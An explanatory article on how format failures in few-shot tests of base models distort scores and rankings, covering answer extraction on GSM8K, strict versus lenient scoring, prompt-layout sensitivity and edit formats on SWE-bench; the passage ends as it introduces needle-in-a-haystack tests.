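# Format failures in few-shot tests of base models, and how they distort comparisons between models

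## How a base model is scored from a few worked examples

A base model is a language model after pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Given some text, it returns a probability for every token that could follow. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. This procedure treats a question like any other text, so the model may continue it with an answer or with another question, as on an exam sheet. A post-trained model is a base model trained further, by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, to follow instructions or solve tasks. Familiar chat assistants are post-trained models, and they answer questions because of that further training.

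Developers still test and compare base models because they must make several expensive decisions before post-training begins. One is which training data to use. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a common procedure in which a developer trains small models on the candidate datasets, tests them, and picks the dataset whose model did best. Another is which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) to use as the starting point for post-training. *Toward Stable and Consistent Evaluation Results* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) names both decisions as uses of base-model scores. Laboratories also compare finished releases. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports a base model that outperforms DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and MiMo-V2.5-Base, and *No Second Run* (2026) ranks seven base models by their average on 13 benchmarks, with second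 and third place only 0.06 points apart (73.13 and 73.07).

The set-up of a test can overturn a ranking of models. Qian and colleagues tested six Norwegian models, alike except for their training data, under two set-ups that differed in how they posed the questions and how they turned the models' probabilities into scores. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was −0.6, which for six models without ties means that the two set-ups ranked only 3 of the 15 pairs in the same order.

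### From prompt to score

To get an answer from a base model, the tester has to make an answer the most likely continuation of the prompt. A few-shot prompt does this by showing several solved examples, then the new question in the same layout with the answer left blank. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives the usual number of examples as three to eight or more, with five standard for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and eight for GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. The examples show both what the task is and what form the answer should take. *APTBench* (2025), a benchmark of base models' potential as agents, uses few-shot prompts mainly to show the form, because base models often struggle with format constraints and the examples make it easier for a program to extract their answers.

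GSM8K is a good example of the whole process. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced this set of 8,500 word problems, which take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. The dataset card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, lists 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. Each solution explains the working in sentences and ends with four hash marks and the final number. In the card's example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The solution calculates 24 for May, adds the 48 from April, and ends with `#### 72`.

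Writing out the working affects a model's score on GSM8K. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. A good output therefore contains several numbers, and the scorer has to identify which one is the final answer.

Suppose the new question, also from GSM8K, asks how many seashells Leigh has if Mimi picks up two dozen, Kyle finds twice as many as Mimi, and Leigh takes a third of Kyle's. The key, which is the reference answer the scorer checks against, is 16. The tester's program writes "Question:" before each solved problem and "Answer:" before its solution, and puts a separator between examples. The *Task Configuration Reference* for the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source program for running such tests, lists a blank line as the default separator. The seashell question comes last, and the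 prompt ends after its "Answer:".

The model then continues the prompt. It has no built-in rule for stopping after one answer, so the program ends the generation when a chosen sequence of characters, called a stop string, appears. "Question:" is a natural choice because it would open the next example. Luan and colleagues, whose examples begin with "Problem:", stop at that word because base models otherwise tend to continue into another question.

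A badly chosen stop string can also make a correct answer count as wrong. On Hugging Face's public leaderboard of open models, a user found that the GSM8K test cut off a model's output at any colon. One model's full answer to a question about typing speeds ended with the correct result, `#### 52`, but the program cut it off at "divide by 3:" and marked it wrong. Hugging Face replied that it had taken the setting unchanged from an early version of the harness, and that it lacked the computing power to rerun more than 6,000 models at once.

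After the model generates its text, a program finds the final answer in it, a step called answer extraction. For GSM8K, the classic tool is a short search pattern. Oumi, a toolkit for training models, uses `#### (\-?[0-9\.\,]+)`, which matches four hash marks, a space, an optional minus sign, and then digits, points or commas. A comment in the code reads "this also tests the formatting of the model". The scorer then compares the extracted string with the answer key. The LM Evaluation Harness's *Scoring & Metrics* page calls this comparison exact match, and a tester can set it to ignore characters such as commas and dollar signs. Each output scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the model's score is the average over all the questions. The scorer doesn't check the working, so a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning also scores 1.

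### Three outputs that contain the right number

Erkan's blog post *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, about the paper of the same name by Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026), shows what models wrote for the seashell question. The table gives three outputs based on that post. The middle column shows the result when the scorer looks for the marker, and the last column shows the result when the scorer takes the last number in the text.

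| Output | Number after `####` | Last number in the text |
|---|---|---|
| The sums 24, 48 and 16, then `#### 16` | 16, right | 16, right |
| The same sums, ending "Leigh had 48 / 3 = 16 seashells." | none, wrong | 16, right |
| The same sums, then a further question with the answer 8 | none, wrong | 8, wrong |

The first output came from a model after soft-prompt tuning, a brief training that adapts a few vectors placed before the input and leaves the model unchanged. The second and third rows are one text by a base model, cut at two points. With "Question:" as a stop string, the text ends where the second row does. Without it, the model repeated the seashell question and this time answered 8. It then wrote an explanation that again reached 16, and began the question a third time. A rule that takes the last number would read 8, 16 or 2 (from "2 dozen"), depending on where the length limit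 cut the text off. All the arithmetic in the first lines is correct.

A scorer can also miss a correctly marked answer if the model keeps generating text after it. The GSM8K scorer in XTuner, another training toolkit, searches only the last 300 characters of an output, on the assumption that the answer is near the end. One repetition of the seashell question with its solution is longer than that, and would push a correct `#### 16` outside the searched text.

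### Format failure, and strict and lenient scoring

The second and third outputs are format failures. A format failure is an output that the scorer cannot read as intended because it departs from the required form, whether or not its content is right. The format rate, written *f*, is the share of a model's outputs that do have the required form:

*f* = (outputs in the required form) / (all outputs)

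Figures in *vSkipper* (2026), a paper on running models faster by skipping some of their layers, provide an example. On the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, the strict scorer could not use 271 of the unmodified model's outputs. Some lacked the marker, and others had something other than a number right after it, as in `#### $21`, where the dollar sign prevents a match. This gives *f* = 1,048/1,319, or 79.5%, which is the highest score the model could have received under that scorer even if all its calculations had been correct.

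Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required form. Lenient scoring tries to accept it wherever and however the model states it, which on GSM8K usually means taking the last number in the output. The tester chooses the required form. Some versions of GSM8K require the words "The answer is" instead of the hash marks, and the framework EvalScope requires the number inside `\boxed{}`, a mathematical typesetting command. One program can apply several rules to the same outputs, as described on the LM Evaluation Harness's *Filters* page, so reporting both strict and lenient scores takes almost no extra work.

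Strict and lenient scores can differ widely. In *zip2zip++* (2026), a paper on compressing the tokens that models process, the small model Phi-3.5-mini scored 37% on GSM8K under the strict rule and 75% under the lenient one. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) computes both scores and uses the lenient one because Google's Gemma 3 models did poorly under the strict rule. Both cases involve post-trained models, so post-training does not eliminate the problem.

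The lenient score can be wrong too. For a larger model in *zip2zip++*, the last-number rule gave 49% and the strict rule gave 66%. The paper adopted a combined rule, which takes the number after the marker if there is one and the last number otherwise, and this raised the score to 70%. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem. In each of three runs, strict extraction failed on 227 to 266 test outputs, while lenient extraction failed on at most one. But the lenient rule sometimes picked an intermediate or unrelated number when the strict result was correct.

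A low score alone does not show whether the model failed to solve the task or solved it in a form the scorer could not read. In a log of a five-shot GSM8K run on Hugging Face, the entry for the typing-speed question lists 52 as the correct answer, 34 as the extracted answer and 0 as the score. The model may have miscalculated, or the extractor may have picked up a number that was never meant as the answer. Finding out which happened requires the full output. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who develop the LM Evaluation Harness, therefore ask testers to publish their extraction code and the models' outputs along with the scores.

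The ambiguity matters more as scores rise. The best base model in *No Second Run* scores 92.80% on GSM8K, which means 95 questions on the full test set were marked wrong. If 3% of its outputs, or about 40, had format failures, these could account for more than a third of the 95.

### Scoring without generated text

Likelihood scoring avoids extraction altogether. The tester supplies a set of possible answers, and the program compares the probabilities that the model gives to each, so the model need not write anything. Biderman and colleagues set out the calculation. For a prompt *x* and a possible answer *a* made up of the tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens, each given everything before it:

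log P(*a* | *x*) = log p(*a*₁ | *x*) + log p(*a*₂ | *x*, *a*₁) + … + log p(*a*ₘ | *x*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ₋₁)

The answer with the highest total counts as the model's choice. Some variants correct for answer length, among other things.

On a multiple-choice question, a model might give the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.05, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.02, and give 0.30 to the word "The". Likelihood scoring compares only the four letters and records B. If the model instead generated text by always taking the most likely token, its response would start with "The", and a strict scorer that expected only a letter would find no answer. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report on building open models for search, uses likelihood scoring for its base models, with five solved examples and the most likely letter from A to D taken as the answer. Its stated reason is that tests of base models should not require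 instruction following.

The method requires a fixed list of answers, which GSM8K does not have, and access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It also does not test whether the model can produce a usable answer by itself, which is what most users want from it.

Format still affects the score, because the tester decides what the possible answers look like. On ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-choice science questions, Biderman and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B, an older base model, scored 72.4% when the program compared the full texts of the answers. When the prompt listed the options and the program compared their letters, it scored 26.5%, about what guessing would give.

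## Why base models depart from the format they are shown

The examples in a few-shot prompt make some continuations more probable than others, but they don't instruct a base model to use a particular format. A format failure occurs when a continuation in another format is still the most probable one despite the examples. Knowing how a model picks up a pattern from its prompt helps explain why this happens.

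### Copying a pattern from the prompt

Language models use attention heads to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes a kind of head that continues repeated sequences. Suppose token B came after token A earlier in the prompt, and A now appears again. One head has already added to each token a record of the token before it. A second head, the induction head, uses these records to find B, the token that followed the earlier A, and raises the probability that B comes next. This works for any A and B, even random tokens.

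Literal copying isn't enough for a few-shot test. In a GSM8K prompt, a model that only copied would follow `####` with the answer to an earlier problem, such as 72. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the attention heads that do this copying also match more loosely, continuing similar contexts in similar ways. This would let a model end any calculation with `####` and a new number.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly at an early stage, when the models also gained most of their ability to use earlier text. They measured this ability as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, where loss is the penalty for giving the actual token a low probability. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced this ability. For large models the evidence is only correlational, so the idea that induction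 heads account for most of this ability remains a hypothesis.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of how induction heads form. It analyses a minimal copying task in a modified version of the transformer, the standard design for language models. Three dimensions of the model's parameter space accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The training time needed for one to form grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadrupled it. The analysis doesn't establish how much induction heads matter in large models.

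In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested what six language models take from examples, using 16 examples per dataset on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing them with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the input. When the examples contained only inputs or only labels, with no pairing between them, scores were close to those without any examples, or worse. The examples mainly conveyed the kind of input, the set of labels and the format for pairing them.

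In their discussion of limitations, Min and colleagues cite two later studies that qualify this result. Kim and colleagues (2022) found that reversed labels, unlike random ones, substantially lower classification scores. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) studied examples with worked reasoning and found that wrong equations did less harm than one might expect, but reasoning taken from a different problem did a lot of harm. So the content of the examples matters more than the finding about random labels suggests.

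Min and colleagues also used likelihood scoring, so no model had to write anything. Their experiments show that examples change which label is most probable, but not that a model will then write its answer in the form shown. Results from Luan and colleagues come closer to showing that models do this. With their short prompt template, the base model Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.00% on Minerva Math, a set of mathematics problems, without examples and 29.04% with them. It could solve many of the problems without examples, since it scored 36.03% with a different prompt that had none. It probably scored zero with the short template because that template shows the boxed form of the final answer only in its examples.

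### Six causes of format failure

Suppose a prompt contains several solved problems, each ending in `####` followed by a number, and then asks how many pens 4 boxes hold if each box holds 12. The correct answer is 48. The table gives an illustrative output for each cause.

| Cause | Possible output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model runs on into a new question | `#### 48 Question: A tray holds 6 eggs. How many do 5 trays hold? Answer: #### 30` | Demonstrated |
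| Its training text favours another form | `The answer is \boxed{48}.` | Inferred for most models |
| It answers before it explains, or the reverse | `50. Each box holds 12 pens, and 4 × 12 = 48.` | Observed, but frequency unknown |
| The examples lie far back in a long prompt | `The boxes hold 48 pens.` | Inferred |
| The checkpoint is too early in training | `12 pens 12 boxes 12 pens 12` | Demonstrated for very early checkpoints |
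| Whitespace, a token boundary or a length limit breaks the form | `4 boxes hold 4 × 12 =` | Effects demonstrated, explanation of the whitespace effect partly inferred |

Every answer in the prompt is followed by another question, so a model that continues the prompt's pattern will run on, writing a new question after its own answer. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, saw this so often that in their text-generation tests they kept only the text up to the first line break. Luan and colleagues used a stop string to guard against the same behaviour. In the table's example, a scorer that takes the first marked number extracts 48, and one that takes the last number extracts 30.

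According to *InfiX-V1*, a base model tends to repeat the template when all the example solutions follow the same steps. The developer, InfiX AI, therefore varies the reasoning in its examples and keeps only the closing phrase the same.

Formats that were common in a base model's training text can lead it away from the format shown in the prompt. In Erkan's example, a model writes `It is Berlin` when the scorer requires `#### Berlin`. Ordinary text contains far more sentences like the first than answers with hash marks. A model trained on many boxed solutions may box its answer, and one trained on many chat transcripts may open with a friendly phrase.

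A simplified calculation shows how such a habit can outweigh a few examples. Let *h* be the odds in favour of the habitual form before the model sees any examples, and suppose each example multiplies the odds of the required form by *r*. After *n* examples, the odds of the required form against the habitual one are

*rⁿ* / *h*

With *h* = 20 and *r* = 2, four examples give the required form odds of 16/20, or 0.8, so a model that always takes the most probable continuation writes the habitual form. Five examples raise the odds to 32/20, or 1.6, and the model switches to the required form. A second model with a weaker habit, *h* = 5, switches after three examples, at 8/5. A four-shot test would record a format failure for the first model and none for the second, even if both could solve the problem equally well. Real models are less regular. Min and colleagues, for instance, found little further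 gain in accuracy beyond eight examples. For most models, it is also an inference that training habits explain the failures, because outsiders can't inspect the training text.

The third cause is that a model may give its answer before its working. In Erkan's seashell example, the wrong answer, 8, came before the explanation. A model generates text from left to right, so an answer can't draw on working that comes after it. The answer may therefore be wrong as well as badly placed, as the much lower score of Cobbe and colleagues' answer-only model suggests. In the table's example, a rule that takes the first number returns 50, and a rule that takes the last returns 48.

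*InfiX-V1* describes this as a trade-off in prompt design. Prompting for a short answer can lead a model to guess early on problems that need several steps, while prompting for written reasoning can lead it to digress on questions that need only recall or reading, and makes the final answer harder to extract. InfiX AI therefore uses reasoning prompts only for questions that take several steps to answer. Neither source reports how often models put the parts in the wrong order.

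The fourth possible cause is distance, meaning that examples far from the question have less influence on format. This is plausible given how developers build and train models, but none of the evidence here tests it directly. InfiX AI trained its model on 13.36 trillion tokens in sequences of about 8,000 tokens. It then extended the length to 32,000, 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, with most of the additional training at 32,000. Nearly all the model's training in copying therefore involved short distances. The architecture may also contribute. In a smaller 27-layer model that InfiX AI built for design experiments, 18 layers use only the most recent 512 tokens, so only nine can draw directly on examples further back. The model may also continue the style of the text just before the question instead of following the format of the examples.

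The fifth cause is that very young checkpoints lack induction heads. Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form at a particular stage of training, before which a model has little ability to copy a pattern of any kind. Luan and colleagues also report that models can't answer in the required way early in pre-training, which contributes to unstable scores across checkpoints. But the heads form early, so their absence can't explain failures in later checkpoints. A later checkpoint that copies simple sequences well but still breaks the format may be weaker at the looser matching that few-shot prompts need, though this is an inference.

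The last cause is a space left at the end of the prompt. Most tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, put a word or number in the same token as the space before it. If a prompt ends in `Answer:`, the model can continue with a single token that contains the space and 42. If the tester leaves a space after the colon, that space becomes its own token, and the model has to continue with 42 alone. *InfiX-V1* explains that models rarely see this split in training and give it a low probability. InfiX AI therefore ends the test question where the answers begin in the examples, and checks each prompt with the tokenizer of the model it is testing.

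In one task, Sclar and colleagues removed the spaces after the double colons in `Passage::` and `Answer::`, and accuracy rose from 24.5% to 54.6%. If their program kept the space at the end of the original prompt, the token boundary there could explain part of the difference. But the edit also removed the space after `Passage::`, so the result doesn't isolate that effect.

A length limit can cut off an output before its final answer, which leaves the scorer nothing to extract, however good the working is. For its base-model tests, InfiX AI allows 512 tokens on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 1,024 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The limits are the same for all models, but models that write longer solutions lose more answers to them.

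### How far scores move when only the layout changes

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues measured how prompt layout affects accuracy. They varied the capitalization, punctuation, spacing and numbering of prompts but kept the wording and examples the same. For each of 53 tasks they tried 10 layouts and computed the spread, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. The median spread was 7.5 points across models and numbers of examples, but it reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, a base model from Meta. With 320 layouts, the spread for the larger LLaMA-2-70B reached 87.6 points on one task.

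These figures come from likelihood scoring, so they reflect how the layout changed which answers the models preferred, not unreadable outputs. When the models had to write their answers, the median spread was larger, between 12 and 28 points depending on the model.

Sclar and colleagues also calculated the share of written answers that matched any of the allowed options, right or wrong, which in such a task is the format rate *f*. Its correlation with accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.76 for the LLaMA-2 models and between 0.93 and 0.96 for two versions of Falcon-7B. Some correlation is unavoidable because a correct answer is always one of the options, but the Falcon models' accuracy closely followed how often they gave a usable answer.

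No layout was best in general. On a task of classifying stereotypes in short passages, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% under likelihood scoring, but lowered it from 61.2% to 33.2% when the scorer matched written answers. A layout that did better than another with one model also did better with a second model in only 56% to 61% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

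The problem has persisted in models newer than LLaMA-2. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on 52 similar tasks, with two examples in each prompt. Written answers were again more sensitive to layout than likelihood scores. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, accuracy was 55% with written answers and 66% with likelihood scoring, and two standard deviations across layouts were 32 points for written answers and 3 for likelihood scoring. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63% with both methods, but two standard deviations were 11 points for written answers and 6 for likelihood scoring.

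Much larger models varied less. On a subset of 10 tasks, the average spread was 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B, against 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. On single tasks, the two large models still varied by as much as 8 to 10 points. Xie, Liang and colleagues analysed 132,000 prompt variants in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* and found a related pattern for wording, in which higher average performance went with lower variance.

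Seleznyov and colleagues also compared ways to reduce the sensitivity. The most successful, Batch Calibration, takes each answer's log-probability and subtracts that answer's average over a batch of questions. It reduced the spread for six of the eight models, but lost its advantage when 90% of the questions belonged to one class. Light fine-tuning on many layouts raised accuracy but reduced the spread for only one model. The small models appear to be instruction-tuned, so these results may not carry over to base models.

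Luan and colleagues tested base models directly, though they changed the wording as well as the layout. On CollegeMath, a set of university mathematics problems, adding examples to a prompt designed for post-trained models lowered the scores of all six base models in their comparison. Gemma-2-27B's score fell from 2.20% to 0.21%, but it scored 35.11% when the examples were in a short template.

### Unequal practice before post-training

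Some of the differences between base models may come from the text used late in pre-training. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, which brings the training text closer to the tasks of post-training. The result is still usually called a base model because instruction training hasn't begun, but it may already have been trained on many questions, worked solutions and fixed answer formats.

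*InfiX-V1*, for example, describes how InfiX AI rewrote encyclopedia articles and scientific texts as problems and explanations for mid-training. InfiX AI also added sequences of tool calls and their results, and software issues paired with the code changes that resolved them. The report says mid-training narrows the gap between pre-training and post-training in three respects, one of which is format. Such data can teach new skills as well as new formats, so a higher score after mid-training doesn't show how much of the gain came from each.

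Two experiments show that practice can change how a model handles format, though neither reproduces mid-training. Min and colleagues tested MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large trained further on many tasks laid out as solved examples. It depended more on the layout of the examples than the other models in the study did, and random labels lowered its scores by less than 1 point. In Erkan's experiments, just 80 steps of soft-prompt tuning were enough to raise the share of correctly formatted answers to between 90% and 100%, while the separate measure of knowledge stayed flat.

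In Luan and colleagues' tests, the gap between two base models depended heavily on the prompt. With an instruction prompt and no examples, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44.34% on six reasoning benchmarks and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.48%, a gap of 39.9 points. With the short template and examples, they averaged 55.35% and 36.88%, and the gap fell to 18.5 points, less than half its original size. Earlier training on instructions is a natural explanation for Qwen's advantage under the first prompt, but the scores alone can't confirm it. The remaining gap may reflect a real difference in mathematical ability, further differences in training, or both.

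Using the same prompt for every model doesn't remove this problem. InfiX AI gave its own base model and seven others identical examples, length limits and scoring rules. Even under those conditions, a model that has already seen many problems in a similar form has an advantage.

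## How SWE-Bench and needle-in-a-haystack tests depend on format

Lack of practice with a format lowers a model's score most when the scorer accepts no other format. SWE-bench, a test of software repair, is nearly that strict, because a program has to apply the model's answer to real source code. Needle-in-a-haystack tests, which check whether a model can find a fact in a long text, are much less strict, because the scorer only has to find the right number or word somewhere in the output.

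### A software issue, a code change and hidden tests

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. Each of the 2,294 resulting tasks has at least one test that fails before the developers' fix and passes after it.

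The model receives the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and code from the project as it stood before the fix, but not the new tests. It answers by describing which lines to change. A program applies the change and runs the tests, and the issue counts as resolved only if the change applies and every test passes. These include the tests for the issue itself and a median of 51 others that check whether the rest of the software still works.

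The projects average 438,000 lines of code, far more than fits in a prompt. Post-trained models often work as agents, searching the files and running commands over many turns. A base model can't easily do this, because each turn it must write a correctly formed command, then stop and wait for the result. Testers can instead give it the relevant files and a few example issues with their repairs, followed by the new issue, and treat the edit it writes next as its answer.

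This set-up resembles the repair step of Agentless, a method by Xia and colleagues (2024) that replaces the agent with a fixed series of steps. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified version. The model first picks the files likely to contain the fault, then writes repairs given the full text of those files. Tests that reproduce the problem help rank the candidate repairs.

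The repairs take the form of search/replace edits. Suppose a project contains this function, which moves a date forward by one month but doesn't advance the year after December:

```
def next_month(year, month):
    month += 1
    if month > 12:
        month = 1
    return year, month
```

A correct edit quotes the lines to change and then gives their replacement:

```
dates.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    if month > 12:
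        month = 1
=======
    if month > 12:
        month = 1
        year += 1
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

The program looks for the search text in the file and puts the new lines in its place. Now suppose the model writes seven spaces instead of eight before `month = 1` in the search text:

```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    if month > 12:
       month = 1
=======
```

When the text a model tries to replace isn't in the file, a program that requires an exact match leaves the code unchanged. The hidden test then fails and the model scores 0, even if its replacement lines are correct. A more tolerant program could ignore differences in spacing, but indentation in Python determines which lines belong to an `if`, so it would sometimes have to guess the intended indentation.

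Longer edits are more likely to fail because the model has to copy more lines of search text exactly. If it copies each line correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, an edit with *n* lines of search text applies with probability *pⁿ*. The developers' fixes in SWE-bench change three functions on average, so a comparable edit might quote 15 lines. An edit of that length applies 86% of the time with *p* = 0.99 but only 46% of the time with *p* = 0.95, so a four-point difference in per-line accuracy becomes a 40-point difference in how often edits apply.

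### Patches that apply and issues resolved

In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues used a different format, the patch file, which gives the position of each change and marks the lines to remove and add. Their prompt included an example patch file. They reported both how many patches applied and how many issues the models resolved. The table shows their results when the prompt contained exactly the files the developers had edited. The last column divides the figure for issues resolved by the figure for patches applied.

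| Model | Patches that applied | Issues resolved | Resolved, as a share of applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 47.00% | 4.80% | 10.2% |
| SWE-Llama 13B | 52.10% | 4.00% | 7.7% |
| SWE-Llama 7B | 54.80% | 3.00% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4 | 13.20% | 1.74% | 13.2% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 12.38% | 0.52% | 4.2% |

These models are out of date, but their results show how much a single score can leave out. Claude 2 resolved almost three times as large a share of issues as GPT-4, yet GPT-4 had the higher success rate among patches that applied. That higher rate is weak evidence of greater skill, because GPT-4 ran on only a quarter of the tasks and its 13.2% amounts to about 10 successes in 76 patches. The tasks where it produced a usable patch may also have been easier. Still, most of the difference between the two overall scores came from how often each model produced a patch that applied.

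For every model in the table, most patches that applied still failed the tests. If all of Claude 2's patches had applied, and had passed at the same rate as those that did, it would have resolved about 10% of the issues. A patch can also fail to apply because of its content rather than its format, as when the model gets the code wrong and quotes a line that isn't in the file.

The two SWE-Llama models show that fine-tuning can help a model follow a format. CodeLlama, a family of models for code, typically answered the prompt with placeholder text or unrelated code. Jimenez and colleagues made the SWE-Llama models by fine-tuning two CodeLlama models on about 10,000 issues paired with the developers' patches. The patches these models wrote applied more often than those of any other model in the test, though Claude 2 still resolved more issues.

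Patch files are probably rare in training text, so Jimenez and colleagues also tried asking for the whole corrected file. Claude 2 resolved 2.2% of the issues this way, compared with 4.8% when it wrote patches. Writing out the whole file avoids the patch syntax, but the model has to reproduce far more text without a mistake.

Shortening the prompt had mixed effects. When the files were cut down to the lines near the real fix, the share of ChatGPT-3.5's patches that applied rose from 12.38% to 23.2%, while Claude 2's barely changed. Part of the gain probably came from tasks that ChatGPT-3.5 could now attempt in full, since only 58.1% of the full prompts had fit in its context window, the maximum length of text it can take in. A shorter prompt may also make a format easier to follow.

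### Training that penalizes malformed edits

Some developers now train models directly on the edit format. In SWE-RL, Wei and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta. For each issue the model writes several outputs, and each output *o* earns a reward:

*R*(*o*) = −1 if the format is wrong, and otherwise the similarity between the model's patch and the developers' patch, from 0 to 1

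A correct repair in the wrong format therefore gets a lower reward than a well-formed edit unrelated to the real fix. The training method then normalizes the rewards for each issue by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose four outputs get −1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation about 0.64, so the adjusted values are −1.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. Training makes the malformed output much less likely and the other three more likely, including the one that scored only 0.3. As long as malformed outputs are common, much of the training signal is about format.

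The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people have checked. For each task, Wei and colleagues generated 500 patches and submitted the one that ranked highest. If the attempts were independent, a model whose edits were usable only 1% of the time would still produce at least one usable edit in 99.3% of tasks. A base model that gets a single attempt has neither the training nor the extra attempts, so comparing the two scores would be a poor measure of their relative skill at repair.

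### Format errors after fine-tuning and in agents

Training on one format can make a model worse at another. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models that developers had fine-tuned on records of agents resolving software issues with the models they started from. The three test tasks, built from the Python web framework Django, were writing a missing method (a function that belongs to a class), completing a half-written one, and repairing a broken one. Each task had 359 test items, which gave 7,539 paired examples across the seven models.

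The share of correct answers fell from 52.4% before fine-tuning to 43.1% after it. Of the answers that went from right to wrong, 47.2% were format or parsing errors and 52.8% were substantive mistakes. In the format errors, the fine-tuned model typically surrounded its code with tags or other text from its agent training, and the test program couldn't read the result.

The split between format errors and substantive errors is approximate. Shibaev and colleagues counted indentation errors as format errors and other syntax errors as substantive, although either kind can come from faulty code or from stray text. Most of the fine-tuned models kept to the required format, and only two, SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands-LM-32B, sometimes failed to follow the instructions.

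In the extreme example, SWE-agent-LM-7B wrote 5.9% of the missing methods correctly, compared with 52.9% for its starting model. In 113 of the 359 cases, the starting model had answered correctly but SWE-agent-LM-7B produced output that the program couldn't run. A 32-billion-parameter model with the same kind of training kept the format, and its score rose from 64.1% to 66.6%.

The order of the two smaller models reversed when Shibaev and colleagues let them work as agents on the same task, with up to ten steps each. SWE-agent-LM-7B then scored 24.5% and its starting model 0.0%. The step limit, as well as format, lowered scores in this second test. Raising the limit from 10 to 75 steps lifted the larger fine-tuned model from 39.6% to 63.5%, which means many runs had run out of steps. The 47.2% can't be used to estimate how base models would score on SWE-bench, because the starting models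 were already instruction-tuned and the tasks weren't from SWE-bench.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models produced usable output on SWE-bench tasks. The study paired four post-trained models with four agent harnesses, the programs that pass information to a model and carry out its commands. Each pairing made four attempts at each of the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would take an experienced developer at least an hour. A run counted as a valid completion if it ended normally and delivered a non-empty patch that the scoring program could apply, even if the patch was wrong. The table gives the results for two of the models.

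| Harness | Kimi K2.7, valid | Kimi K2.7, solved | DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, valid | DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAgents | 25.56% | 15.56% | 99.44% | 31.11% |
| OpenCode | 95.00% | 48.89% | 99.44% | 32.22% |
| Pi CLI | 96.11% | 42.22% | 94.44% | 35.56% |
| Codex CLI | 39.44% | 10.56% | 99.44% | 36.11% |

DeepSeek's model would rank well ahead of Kimi in a test with only DeepAgents or only Codex CLI, but behind it in a test with only OpenCode or only Pi CLI. Kimi's solved rate is low exactly where its valid rate is low. DeepSeek's model almost always delivered a usable patch but never solved much more than a third of the tasks, so it failed mainly because its repairs were wrong.

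Unlike the format rate *f*, the valid rate also falls when a run crashes or exceeds its time limit. With DeepAgents, Kimi had nearly twice as many runtime errors as another model, MiniMax M3. The score can also exceed the valid rate, since 25 runs across all the pairings resolved their issue but didn't count as valid because they ended abnormally.

### Hidden facts and the words that open the answer

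In a needle-in-a-haystack (NIAH) test, the tester puts a short fact (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model for it at the end. Varying the text's length shows how far back the model can still find the fact. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun et al., 2024) extends this idea to 13 tasks, eight of which use needles. A typical needle gives a seven-digit "special magic number" for a keyword, and the haystack is often made up of essays by the investor Paul Graham.

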